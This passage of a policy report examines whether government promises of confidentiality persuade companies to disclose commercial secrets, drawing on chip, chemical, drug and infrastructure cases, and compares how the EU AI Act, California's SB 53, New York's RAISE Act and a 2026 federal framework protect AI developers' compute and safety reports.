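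These studies of court decisions all concern public disclosure. A company that leaves a customer's name out of its annual report hides it from the SEC as well as from rivals, so the results can't show whether the company would have told the SEC privately. Court decisions about employees can also affect how much research a company does and whom it hires, which might change its disclosures for reasons unrelated to leaks.

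### Asking executives, and testing the promise itself

In a 2005 survey, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal asked about 400 finance executives what stopped their companies from disclosing more. Roughly three in five cited the risk of giving away secrets or harming their competitive position. More, about seven in ten, worried about setting a disclosure precedent that would be hard to maintain. That worry might explain why a developer that doesn't mind revealing one compute figure still refuses to publish it. It matters less under a rule that requires quarterly reports, because the rule has already set the precedent.

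The executives were talking about voluntary disclosure to investors. Fear of competitors is also a respectable reason to give for staying silent, and few executives would tell a researcher that they do so because the news is bad.

None of these researchers varied the promise of confidentiality while keeping the report secret. Survey methodologists have done that with ordinary people. Singer, Von Thurn and Miller reviewed the experiments in 1995 and found that stronger assurances made people somewhat more willing to respond when the questions were sensitive, but made no clear difference otherwise. Participants could decline without penalty, and most had no competitors or lawyers, so we can't infer much about companies from the size of the effect. But the pattern probably applies to companies too. A stronger promise should increase a developer's willingness to answer a question about how it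 protects its model weights more than its willingness to give notice that a run will exceed 10^26 operations.

### Adjusting the results for 15 AI companies

| Study | What changed | Did the government know anyway? | Main result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bernard and colleagues | Profits become public above a size limit | Yes, through tax filings | 8% avoid publication, 4% avoid audits | Covers only companies near the limit |
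| Jank and colleagues | Short positions become public at 0.5% | Yes | Positions stay just below 0.5% for 22–55% longer | Motive is uncertain |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Publication is delayed | Yes | Hidden shares perform better | Covers only funds that asked |
| Dambra and colleagues | Draft filings stay private, less paperwork | Yes | 21 more IPOs a year | Boom in drug companies |
| Cheng | Privacy and lighter paperwork, separately | Yes | Privacy raises completion by 56%, lighter paperwork has no effect | Failed private filings are invisible |
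| Gallagher | Large companies' drafts stay private | Yes | No noticeable increase in IPOs | One year, few companies |
| Li and colleagues | Rivals learn less from employees | No | Companies reveal less about customers | Court decisions have other effects |

The European and American results suggest that secrecy often matters more to companies than paperwork, but they come from cases where publication was certain. A rival would learn what a company reported to BIS only if the report leaked. Suppose publishing its profits would cost a small British company £6,400, roughly what the company in the earlier example paid to avoid publication. If a government agency merely held the figures and had a 2 percent chance of leaking them, the expected cost would be £128. An audit costs that company several thousand pounds, so it would now mind the audit far more than the risk of a leak.

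AI developers differ from other firms because their secrets are worth so much more than their paperwork costs. If the chance of a leak is between 0.3 and 2 percent, as in the earlier examples, the expected loss from leaks is $600,000 to $4 million for training plans, but only $30,000 to $200,000 for the total compute of a finished run. Paperwork costs $100,000 to $1 million a year. Secrecy therefore probably still ranks above paperwork as a concern for training plans. This is doubtful for the compute figure, although reporting that one number would also take very little work.

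The percentages apply much less well to AI developers. If each of 15 developers independently had an 8 percent chance of behaving like the European companies, there would still be a 29 percent chance that none did. The European estimate also applies to companies that could stay below a limit by giving up about 6.5 percent of their assets. A developer planning a run of 10^27 operations would have to cut it by 90 percent to stay below 10^26, and would no longer have a leading model. Smaller developers whose runs would only just pass the threshold are more likely to avoid it this way.

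The companies Bernard and colleagues studied resemble AI developers in one respect. A small company often has only one main business, so its accounts show how that business is doing, whereas a large company's accounts combine many businesses. A compute report would also describe a single project, even if it came from a company as large as Google, so a rival could learn more from it than from the company's published accounts.

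None of these results measures the fear of regulation. Tax authorities already knew the European companies' profits, and the SEC read every draft filing, so companies couldn't hide this information from the government by keeping it from the public. This makes it easier to isolate the fear of competitors, but a developer that hides a training run would be hiding it from the government too. The short-selling rules come closest to testing whether firms hide information from the government, because some investors may keep their positions below 0.2 percent to avoid reporting them to the regulator. The German records begin at 0.2 percent, so those investors don't appear in them.

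## How chip, chemical and drug makers responded to promises of confidentiality

The statistical studies mostly compare publishing information with keeping it private. A few times, a government or an international inspectorate has asked firms for commercial secrets and promised to keep them confidential, which is closer to what BIS offered AI developers. Some industries helped write the promise and then campaigned for it, while others left the most sensitive questions blank. Firms' fear of leaks to competitors explains only part of the difference in their responses.

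### What chipmakers left out in 2021

During the chip shortage of 2021, carmakers idled factories because they couldn't get semiconductors, and the Commerce Department wanted to know where the chips were going. Fortune (2021) reported that its officials had been asking for months, but many companies had refused to hand over business data. On 24 September, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a questionnaire, *Request for Public Comments on Risks in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2021), with 13 questions for chipmakers and their suppliers and another 13 for companies that buy chips. It asked producers about their stocks, order backlogs and any plans to expand. It also asked them to name the three biggest customers for each product and give each customer's share of sales.

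Firms had until 8 November to answer. The White House's *Readout of Biden Administration Convening to Discuss and Address Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2021) described the request as voluntary and as a way to improve trust, but Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned companies that she might use the Defense Production Act if they didn't respond.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) promised not to publish proprietary information and to protect it from disclosure. To get this protection, a firm had to mark every confidential page, supply a public version and say which law entitled it to secrecy. The notice didn't name a law that would protect the answers or a penalty for leaking them. BIS has given stronger assurances in a compulsory survey of the same industry, the *U.S. Microelectronics Industrial Base Assessment*. There it cites the Defense Production Act, says the answers can't be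 obtained through Freedom of Information Act requests and promises to publish only combined figures. No comparable public dispute over that survey is well known, although companies also gain less by objecting when they have to answer.

The 2021 request alarmed the government of South Korea, whose two largest chipmakers, Samsung and SK Hynix, dominate the memory chip market. In a rare public statement, the trade ministry called the request "vast" and objected that it covered trade secrets (The Korea Times, 2021). The industry minister told parliament that it was unusual for Washington to ask individual firms for internal data (KED Global, *S.Korea shows rare unease against US request for Samsung data*, 2021). In Taiwan, TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, said it wouldn't hand over confidential client information (Caixin, *Top Chipmaker TSMC Rebuffs U.S. Request for Supply Chain Information*,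 2021).

The South Korean chipmakers feared leaks to customers as well as competitors. *South Korean chip firms to omit detailed data* (Lee and Yang, 2021) cites a person briefed on the matter, who said a leak would make it very easy for a client to choose one chipmaker over another. Memory chips are fairly standard, so a buyer who knows that a supplier's warehouse is full can demand a lower price. To use invented figures, a leak that cut prices by 1 percent on $20 billion of annual sales would cost the chipmaker $200 million a year.

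An analyst quoted in the same article raised a different problem, the geopolitical risk of giving Washington information about Chinese customers. BIS could use a list of those customers to decide which exports to restrict, even if it never published the list.

Caixin's *Chipmaker TSMC Assures Customer Confidentiality in Data Submission to Washington* (2021) describes the three documents that TSMC filed. The table combines that description with company statements from Bloomberg's *All Major Chipmakers Pledge to Give U.S. Requested Data*, The Nation Thailand's *Samsung, SK hynix withhold key data in US request* (2021) and Lee and Yang's article.

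| Company | What it submitted | What it left out | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | A partly completed public form and two restricted documents | Anything specific to a customer | Customers' confidentiality |
| Samsung | Data agreed in talks with Commerce | All customer information | Contracts forbid disclosure |
| SK Hynix | Data agreed in talks with Commerce | Some details of customers, sales and stocks | Customers' trust |
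| Tower Semiconductor | Customers' industries, without names | Backlog details, product attributes, last month's sales | Non-disclosure agreements |
| ASE | A mostly blank public form and a restricted data sheet | Not known | None reported |

TSMC and ASE both used the restricted channel, so they evidently trusted it with some information. Outsiders can't see what those documents contain, and a chipmaker had good reason to tell its customers that it had protected them, so the public statements may exaggerate how much the firms held back.

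If the statements are accurate, the promise of confidentiality did not persuade TSMC or Samsung to disclose any customers' names. One reason is that customers also had rights over this information, and a promise from BIS to Samsung didn't release Samsung from its contracts with them. Raimondo's threat might have helped if she had carried it out, because the DPA gives firms a defence against customers' lawsuits when they obey an order, but not when they volunteer information. A foreign court might not have accepted that defence.

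Commerce seems to have tolerated many of the omissions. South Korea's finance ministry told The Japan Times (2021) that its companies had been negotiating with the United States over how much to submit, and Samsung and SK Hynix both said they had consulted Commerce. Raimondo called the heads of all the major chipmakers in the two weeks before the deadline and told Bloomberg that they had all promised to comply.

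The U.S. Department of Commerce eventually received more than 150 responses. Its *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* (2022) praised their quality and gave only combined results, such as a fall in buyers' median stock of hard-to-get chips from 40 days in 2019 to less than five in 2021. *U.S. Commerce Dept says chips shortage to persist, will review some prices* (Shepardson, 2022) reported that Raimondo admitted Commerce hadn't received what it needed in a few cases and would have to go "company by company". She wouldn't say which companies had failed to comply. She doesn't appear to have used the DPA against them, and there is no well-known case of a restricted answer leaking.

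### Why chemical makers accepted inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in 1993, required more of companies than filling out a questionnaire. It bans chemical weapons, and because ordinary factories can make their ingredients, it also sends international inspectors into civilian plants. An inspector might come from a country whose companies compete with the plant's owner.

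American chemical companies nevertheless campaigned for the treaty. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997) records a hearing nine days before the Senate approved the treaty. Frederick Webber, the president of the Chemical Manufacturers Association, testified that his industry had at first shared many of the critics' worries and had made protecting business secrets its top priority. He said it had worked with successive administrations for about 20 years, helped write the rules on inspections and record-keeping, and tested them repeatedly.

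The rules limited how much inspectors could learn at each stage:

- **Declarations.** The government expected about 2,000 American plant sites to report. More than 90 percent of them would fill in a three-page form giving the plant's location and a broad range for its output, without naming the chemicals.
- **Routine inspections.** About 40 American commercial sites a year would receive one. A "facility agreement", negotiated with the company's help, would set out in advance what the inspectors could see.
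- **Challenge inspections.** Another country could request one if it suspected a violation. Under "managed access", officials would consult the company and then negotiate with the inspectors over which places and records to open.

The treaty has a separate annex on confidentiality, which has the same legal force as the rest of the text, according to the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis*. Companies could refuse entry until the government obtained a search warrant, and the government could reject individual inspectors.

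William Reinsch, who ran the Commerce Department bureau that later became BIS, told the committee that under a facility agreement, a company would identify the areas and procedures it didn't want anyone to see, and the agreement would keep inspectors away from them. He was answering a question about Dixie Chemical, a Texas company whose vice president, Ralph Johnson, had testified against the treaty. Joe Biden, then a senator, noted that Johnson hadn't called the paperwork onerous. Johnson agreed that his concern was that a visitor could copy Dixie's processes by seeing how it arranged its production line or what temperatures it used. Johnson is only one witness, but he was more concerned about leaks than paperwork, while the trade associations' letters about compute reporting put paperwork first.

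Trial inspections also produced less reassuring evidence. Kathleen Bailey of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory described a government-sponsored mock inspection of a plant that made rocket propellant. Samples taken outside the building revealed the chemicals in the propellant and a good deal about how the plant made it, all of which was classified. Managed access to a building would do little to protect secrets that can be learned from samples taken outside it. Reinsch replied that the Defense Department had developed procedures to control what inspectors learned from their analytical equipment. Bailey answered that an inspector could hide a sample in an object such as a ballpoint pen and analyse it elsewhere.

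Both may have been right, since procedures that keep an honest inspector from learning too much may not stop a spy. A propellant plant is also an unusually sensitive test case. But the chemical companies had seen how the rules worked in practice before they had to rely on them, and AI developers had no such chance before BIS sent its first survey.

The companies also had money at stake. Treaty members would have to restrict some chemical trade with countries that stayed out, and the American industry exported more than $60 billion of chemicals a year. Webber argued that the treaty would make other countries adopt controls that American companies already faced. A company that expects to lose export sales if the treaty fails will accept a risk of leaks it might otherwise refuse. The industry's support therefore doesn't prove that it fully believed the promise of confidentiality.

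Senator Jesse Helms, the committee's chairman, objected that Webber's association had only 191 members, while the treaty would affect at least 3,000 businesses. Smaller companies had fewer lawyers and lobbyists to protect them. But a third of the association's members had annual sales below $100 million. The Federation of American Scientists' *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective* adds that another association, with over 260 mostly small members, also supported ratification.

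### Why drug makers resisted a similar promise

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspectors. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol to add them. By 2000 the draft's rules on managed access were nearly identical to the chemical treaty's, according to *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States* (Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues, 2000), a joint article by members of the Federation of American Scientists and of PhRMA, the main association of American drug makers.

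PhRMA accepted that companies should declare relevant plants each year and that inspectors should be able to investigate alleged violations. It opposed visits to plants that nobody had accused of a violation, because it thought the risk to companies' secrets and reputations outweighed the benefit. The federation, by contrast, considered those visits essential.

PhRMA's support for challenge inspections was also limited. It wanted three-quarters of the protocol's governing body to approve each one, after evidence amounting to "probable cause". Industry assumed that such inspections would never happen at a legitimate commercial plant, according to Tucker (1998) in *Strengthening the BWC*, and so was willing to accept them.

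PhRMA and the main biotechnology association had both supported the chemical treaty, so drug makers weren't opposed to all inspections. The wording of the secrecy rules therefore can't by itself explain why they resisted the biological protocol. The chemical treaty largely exempted biological production, and drug makers had more to lose under the protocol.

A production strain of bacteria can be worth far more than a sample of an industrial chemical. A stolen chemical sample may reveal a recipe, but a thief with a few living cells can grow more of the strain. In a 1999 law on the negotiations, Congress recognised that one strain could represent much of a company's investment and that losing it during an inspection could cost billions of dollars. The chance of a leak (p) may have been similar under both treaties, while the damage (L) was much greater under the biological one.

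Drug makers also became warier of foreign inspectors after Russian inspectors visited a Pfizer plant in Indiana in 1994. The visit took place under a separate agreement between Russia, Britain and the United States, and the State Department handled it poorly. The 1999 law called for trial inspections with industry, but Inside Defense reported in November 2004, three years after the protocol failed, that a group of industry experts was still proposing guidelines for them. CSIS (2004), the Washington think tank that sponsored the group, cited the chemical industry's help with the chemical weapons treaty as the example to follow.

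Some of the industry's worries had nothing to do with leaks. PhRMA's list of concerns in *Industry's Role, Concerns, and Interests* includes damage to companies' reputations and costly new regulation as well as the loss of business secrets. In an article by Seachrist, industry critics of "clarification visits", which would settle questions about a company's declaration, complained that such a visit would bring the same bad press as an accusation. Keeping a vaccine maker's methods secret does little to protect its reputation if newspapers report that weapons inspectors visited its factory.

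The negotiations collapsed in July 2001, when the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft. He argued that the draft wouldn't improve anyone's ability to verify compliance and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. He told USINFO (2001), a government news service, that it was incorrect to attribute the decision to lobbying by drug companies.

His denial is self-interested but plausible. Tucker reported that the Defense, Energy and Commerce departments had favoured less intrusive inspections for years, partly to protect the government's own biodefence and military secrets. Biological weapons are also much harder to find than chemical ones. A 50-litre fermentor, the same kind of equipment used to make vaccines or yogurt, can produce a militarily useful amount of anthrax within weeks. In 2010 Mahley added that the government had worried that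 many people saw the chemical treaty as a model for the protocol (Dando and Whitby, 2025). Critics of the decision included Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), who called it a huge mistake in the subtitle of *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*.

The drug makers' demands still probably helped to defeat the protocol indirectly. Klotz and colleagues proposed that a plant's own managers should decide what inspectors could see. This would reassure an honest company, but it would also help a dishonest one. Every such concession made it easier for officials to argue that inspections wouldn't catch anyone. Reporting a compute figure creates less conflict between secrecy and oversight, because a regulator can read the whole report and still keep it secret. The conflict would return if inspectors had to visit a data centre to check the figure.

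### A promise few companies used

In 2002 Congress passed a law to encourage companies to tell the government about weaknesses in power grids, banks, chemical plants and other critical infrastructure. Companies had feared that anyone could obtain such reports through FOIA. The law exempted voluntary reports from FOIA and similar state laws, and restricted their use in civil lawsuits. A federal employee who knowingly leaked one could be imprisoned for up to a year and lose their job. This promise was stronger than the one in section 705(d) of the DPA in that it explicitly mentioned FOIA and limited how the reports could be used.

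The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) opened its Protected Critical Infrastructure Information program in February 2004. By January 2006 it had received 289 submissions, or about three a week nationwide, and had accepted 266 of them, according to *Information Sharing* (2006), a report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency.

GAO found that companies still feared careless storage and accidental release, and thought the government might use their information in later legal or regulatory action. One reason for doubt was that the program's manager could decide which federal officials saw a submission, without the company's consent. Another was that the criminal penalties didn't cover contractors or state officials. No court had tested the law, and DHS had missed three of its own deadlines in 2005 for issuing the final rules.

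The low number of submissions isn't a very good measure of distrust, because a company could have believed DHS's promise of confidentiality and still sent nothing. DHS hadn't told companies what information it needed or how it would use it, and it hadn't issued any public warnings based on what it had received. Companies faced no penalty for ignoring the program and could see no benefit from taking part, so even a small risk of a leak was enough to deter them.

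In a few cases the guarantee clearly mattered. DHS's cybersecurity staff said they had received incident information that its owners wouldn't have provided without the law's protection. Officials from one state refused to give the Federal Emergency Management Agency some information until the program could protect it, and the agency then used that information to develop advice on dam security. In both cases, federal officials wanted specific information and could explain why they wanted it.

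A year later, GAO (2007) still described distrust of DHS and fear that information would be released as recurring barriers. But the count of 289 predates the final rules, and WaterWorld's *DHS critical infrastructure program welcomes new partners* reports that DHS took account of industry's comments when it wrote them. The early figures can't show whether companies came to trust the program later.

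### When secrecy costs nothing

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company must notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before it makes a new chemical, and it can mark parts of the notice as confidential. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office reported that about 95 percent of these notices contained confidentiality claims. EPA officials told the auditors that they had the resources to challenge only about 14 submissions a year, and that companies changed nearly all the claims the agency challenged.

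This suggests that many companies claimed more secrecy than they needed. It doesn't show that most claims were unjustified, because EPA presumably challenged the ones that looked weakest. Competitors would want to know the identity of a chemical that isn't yet on sale. But a company risked almost nothing by claiming confidentiality and might reveal something by mistake if it didn't, so a cautious lawyer would always claim it.

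Trade associations' requests that BIS keep compute reports secret are also weak evidence of fear, because the associations gave up nothing by asking. Firms give stronger evidence when they sacrifice something for secrecy, as European companies did when they stayed small to avoid publishing their profits. The EPA confidentiality claims also kept information only from the public, since the agency received the full notices. Companies had to file those notices to sell their chemicals, so their compliance doesn't show that the promise of secrecy persuaded any of them to report.

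Since Congress changed the law in 2016, chemical companies have had to justify most confidentiality claims when they make them. EPA has to review a share of the claims, and most protection expires after ten years unless the company renews it. A similar requirement for compute reports would reveal more about which facts developers consider sensitive, although BIS's rule of treating every survey answer as confidential is simpler and probably more reassuring to them.

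### When firms believe a promise

Firms seem to have been most willing to accept a promise of secrecy when they knew in advance what the government would ask, who would see the answers and what officials would do with them. The chemical makers knew all of this and had also tested the procedures. The companies that ignored the infrastructure program knew almost none of it, even though the law was strong. Much of the legal text deals with the penalty for leaking, but firms rarely mentioned it when explaining their decisions, except to complain that it didn't cover everyone.

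Incentives could explain much of the same pattern. The chemical makers wanted to protect their exports, while the infrastructure owners had nothing obvious to gain. Chipmakers that were guarded in 2021 became more forthcoming when money was on offer. Samsung and TSMC later applied to the Commerce Department for manufacturing subsidies, which required detailed confidential information about their businesses, and each won billions of dollars. In NIST's *Handling of Confidential Information*, the subsidy office assures applicants that Commerce has a "long and successful track record" of protecting such material. The applicants applied even though they knew about the department's computer break-ins as well as anyone.

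We can't separate these explanations with only a handful of cases. The comparison between the two treaties is the most useful, because PhRMA supported one and resisted visits under the other although their secrecy rules were very similar. But the value of the secrets, the likelihood of an inspection and the industry's past experience also differed between the two. The cases are also well known partly because firms protested, so they probably exaggerate how often firms distrust a promise of confidentiality. They leave out the industry surveys that BIS has run for decades, mostly without a public dispute.

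The cases suggest that AI companies would object to some questions more than others. A developer's total training compute is its own secret, while a cloud provider's answer about who uses a cluster may also reveal a customer's secret. BIS could learn more from trials like the chemical industry's. It could ask developers to complete its questionnaire for an imaginary training run, let their security staff try to break into the system that stores the answers, and then ask the developers which questions they would still refuse to answer about a real run.

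## How newer AI laws and technical designs protect reported information

Since BIS sent its survey in January 2024, the European Union, California and New York have adopted AI laws with their own secrecy rules. All three laws use compute thresholds, but only the EU's requires developers to record how much compute they used to train a model. Unlike a confidentiality guarantee, asking for less information reduces the damage a leak could do, so it helps even firms that expect hackers to break into government computers.

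### The EU's documentation form

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document training compute. They must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model passing 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will. The Commission must publish a list of models that pose a systemic risk, but competitors can't see from the list how much compute each model used.

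A voluntary code of practice, completed in July 2025, includes a standard form for the documentation, called the *Model Documentation Form*. Under this form, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, receives the most detail.

| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Nothing |
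| Number of weights | Two significant figures | A range | A range |
| Amount of training data | Two significant figures | One significant figure | Nothing |
| Training time | Number of days | A range | Nothing |
| Energy used in training | Two significant figures | Two significant figures | Nothing |
| Compute for a sample task after training | Two significant figures | Two significant figures | Nothing |

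*Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) describes this as sending sensitive information to narrower audiences. The number of readers affects the risk of a leak. If each of the EU's 27 member states had one authority with a 0.5 percent chance of leaking a figure, the chance of at least one leak would be about 13 percent.

The form doesn't hide the compute figure from national authorities very well, though. Suppose a developer trains a model with 1.6 trillion weights on 32 trillion tokens, using about 3 × 10^26 operations. A national authority could learn the order of magnitude of the compute (10^26), the approximate amount of training data (3 × 10^13 tokens), and the number of operations needed to generate 100,000 tokens (3.2 × 10^17). Running a model takes about two operations per weight for each token, so the authority could calculate that this one uses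 about 1.6 trillion weights. Multiplying the weights by the tokens and then by six gives 2.9 × 10^26 operations, which is close to the true figure. This estimate covers only pretraining, but it is much more precise than the reported order of magnitude.

The overlap between answers lets the AI Office check a developer's arithmetic, for example by comparing the compute figure with the number of days each type of chip ran. A form without any overlap would protect secrets better but make mistakes and lies harder to notice.

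Developers keep the form themselves and send items from it only when the AI Office asks for them, so most of the time nobody in government has it. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose. The European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) requires developers to have the documentation ready when they put a model on the market and to keep old versions for ten years. By the time the model is on the market, the compute total of its finished training run has already lost some of its value to a rival. The threshold notice can come much earlier, but it reveals less.

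### What the EU promises

Article 78 of the European Union's AI Act imposes confidentiality on the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act, which should include contractors. They may request only data that is strictly necessary, must protect it with adequate cybersecurity, and must delete it once they no longer need it. Section 705(d) of the Defense Production Act doesn't require any of this. A deletion rule might have removed the data from CISA's chemical security tool before the 2024 intrusion.

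Article 78 has several exceptions. Authorities may still exchange information with each other and issue warnings. The Commission may also share confidential information with foreign regulators that have agreed to protect it, so an American developer's answers to the Commission could reach an American agency. The article also doesn't override the EU's protections for journalists and whistleblowers who reveal trade secrets.

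The article sets no penalty for leaking, whereas an American official who willfully leaks a DPA report can go to prison. But EU officials have a general duty of professional secrecy, and a firm can sue the EU for damages. In *Adams v Commission* (1985), the Court of Justice held the Commission liable for half the losses of a man who had informed on his employer, the drug maker Hoffmann-La Roche, because the Commission hadn't protected his identity. An AI developer would still have to prove how much money it lost because of a leaked compute figure, which would be no easier in Europe than in the United States.

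EU law also lets the public request documents from the Commission. The Commission can refuse in order to protect a company's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. FOIA's exemption 4 has no such override, so in this respect a developer's information is a little safer in the United States.

The penalties on firms are much larger than the DPA's. A developer that gives the Commission false or incomplete information can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, the maximum is $600 million, so a 20 percent chance of being caught would make the expected fine $120 million. With the other figures from the earlier example, this firm would hide its run only if it expected reporting it to bring regulatory costs above about $118 million without a confidentiality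 guarantee, or $120 million with one, so the guarantee makes little difference. The Commission would probably fine a first offender far less than the maximum.

A post on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that the EU protects companies too well, because a company can obstruct regulators by asserting trade secrecy with little evidence. This seems a minor problem for training compute, because Article 78 restricts what authorities may request and disclose but doesn't let a developer refuse a valid request on the grounds that the answer is secret. A developer could still dispute whether the AI Office needs a particular item, which might take months.

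### Why Meta and xAI held back

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the EU code in 2025, but Meta refused. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. His complaint was about regulation rather than leaks, and Meta had published the training compute of Llama 3.1 a year earlier, so the company probably did not refuse in order to protect such figures.

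xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which left out the chapter containing the documentation form. It said that other parts of the code would harm innovation and that the copyright rules overreached. Neither company could have kept its compute from the AI Office by refusing, because the Act requires the documentation whether or not a developer signs the code.

Google was the most explicit about secrecy. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, warned that changes to copyright law, slower approvals and requirements that exposed trade secrets could slow AI development in Europe. Google still signed, so it evidently thought the benefits outweighed its concern about secrecy. Those benefits include an easier way to show that it complies with the Act.

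### What California and New York ask instead

California's *Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. When developers release such a model, they must publish a report with basic facts such as its release date and intended uses. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also include summaries of their risk assessments. The law doesn't require any of these developers to report how much compute they used.

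A competitor could infer from the published report that the model had passed 10^26 operations. But a developer can publish the same kind of report for its smaller models, as many did before the law. If it does so for every model, publishing a report reveals nothing about compute. This is much like the pooling that Gertner and colleagues described.

The more sensitive reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers must send it summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risks from models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. All developers above the threshold must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The office must restrict the summaries to staff with a specific need to know, and both the summaries and the incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

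The state may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. It must first "strongly consider" the risk to trade secrets, but the developer can't veto the transfer. Developers may remove trade secrets from the documents they publish if they keep the full version for five years and, as far as they safely can, describe what they removed and why. This at least makes it harder to claim secrecy without giving a reason, a practice Cofone and Strandburg objected to.

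New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The final text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies much of California's law, including the threshold, but protects secrets slightly less. The state's new AI office must take "reasonable" rather than "necessary" precautions with internal-use reports. It may send both these reports and incident reports to any government body, and "may consider" the risk to trade secrets when it does.

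The New York law also seems to contain a drafting error. It exempts internal-use reports from the state's records law if a developer files them under section 1421, but the duty to file them is in section 1422. Lawmakers probably copied the wording from California and then moved the duty. A court would most likely apply the exemption anyway, since it would otherwise cover nothing. A cautious developer might still mark its reports as trade secrets, which the general records law also protects.

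New York could also ask about training compute without a new law. Large developers have to file a statement of their ownership and contact details every two years, and it must contain "all the information required by the office". The exemption for incident and internal-use reports doesn't mention this statement. If the office added a question about compute, developers might have to rely on the records law's general protection for business information, which applies only if disclosure would substantially harm their competitive position. The US Supreme Court abandoned a similar test for FOIA in 2019.

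Developers accepted California's SB 53 fairly readily. Anthropic endorsed it before it passed, saying that it would formalise what leading developers already did, and OpenAI and Meta made approving statements after the governor signed it. The law may have been easier to accept because it does not require six-month training plans or compute totals. It also creates no licensing system, so developers had less reason to fear regulatory consequences.

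### The secret federal framework

President Trump's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), set up the voluntary federal review of new models. Developers can let the government use a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the review covers, using a classified test of their hacking abilities instead of a compute threshold. The order contains no request for compute figures.

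The order promises "appropriate" rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. Limits on use would fill the biggest gap in section 705(d), which lets the government use a report against the firm that filed it. But the order leaves the terms to the review's unpublished framework and gives companies no rights they can enforce in court.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites people briefed on White House meetings, who said the models would stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them. That would be much safer than the email notifications BIS proposed in 2024. But officials from several parts of the administration would take part in the review, so more people could learn a developer's secrets.

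Employees would also have limited access to a model during the review. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, took this to mean the developer's own staff. If that is right, a developer that uses its unreleased models for research could lose up to a month of that work, and promises of secrecy would not reduce that loss.

The largest developers know much more than this. Axios reports in *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, and that the White House then went through the finished version with a wider group of companies. A developer that wasn't invited can't find out who would see its model, which makes the promise of confidentiality hard to trust. Stan argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) that the secrecy favours the biggest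 firms.

On 1 September 2026, the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain the framework, naming BIS as one of the defendants (*Complaint*, 2026). The group also wanted to know which companies took part and what legal authority the government had (Allen, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). On 30 October the government refused to release anything, despite a September agreement with the group (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

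Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's list of what it withheld. The government withheld the seven-page framework by citing national security, another secrecy statute and the privilege for internal government discussions. It had used another 28 records to tell AI labs which partners could use a model early. The government also called these records confidential commercial information, because it had taken the partners' names from customer lists received in confidence.

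The government defended records derived from companies' secrets when an outsider asked for them, which might mildly reassure a developer that worries about its rivals. It isn't known whether the courts will agree. The secrecy statute the government cited, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, also generally stops governments from using the threat information that companies share under it to regulate those companies' lawful activities. A customer list may not count as threat information, but Congress could write a similar limit for compute reports.

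The main objection to the secret framework is that the public can't judge how the government regulates AI. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision not to publish it "baffling" in a post on X (Fortune, 2026). The government may have good reason to classify the hacking tests, since publishing them could help people cheat or attack computers. The case for keeping the confidentiality rules secret seems weaker, since the EU, California and New York all publish their rules while keeping companies' answers private.

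Congress could replace the framework. Three main bills would put a new AI regulator in the Commerce Department, according to a December 2026 comparison by Transformer, but none was law in early December. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored one of them, the FRONTIER Act, argued in August that AI governance belongs in a civilian agency, where people can see and question it. All three bills would let the government block dangerous models, so even a strong secrecy clause would do little to reassure a developer that mainly feared having its model blocked.

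| Rules | Compute reported | Recipient | Who else may see reports | Maximum fine on the firm | Penalty for a leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA, with BIS's 2024 proposal | Notice of runs above 10^26 | BIS | Probably other agencies, or anyone if national defense requires it | $10,000, or more under general sentencing law | Fine, up to a year in prison |
| EU AI Act | Notice above 10^25, total on request | Commission and its AI Office | National authorities, some foreign regulators | 3% of turnover or €15 million | None in Article 78 |
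| SB 53 | None | Office of Emergency Services | Legislature, governor, other agencies | $1 million | None specific to these reports |
| RAISE Act | None listed | State AI office | Any government body | $1 million, then $3 million | None specific to these reports |
| 2026 federal framework | None in the order | Several agencies | Unpublished | None in the order | Unpublished |

BillTrack50 (2025) gives the figure for California's fine.

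### Reporting a range or a yes

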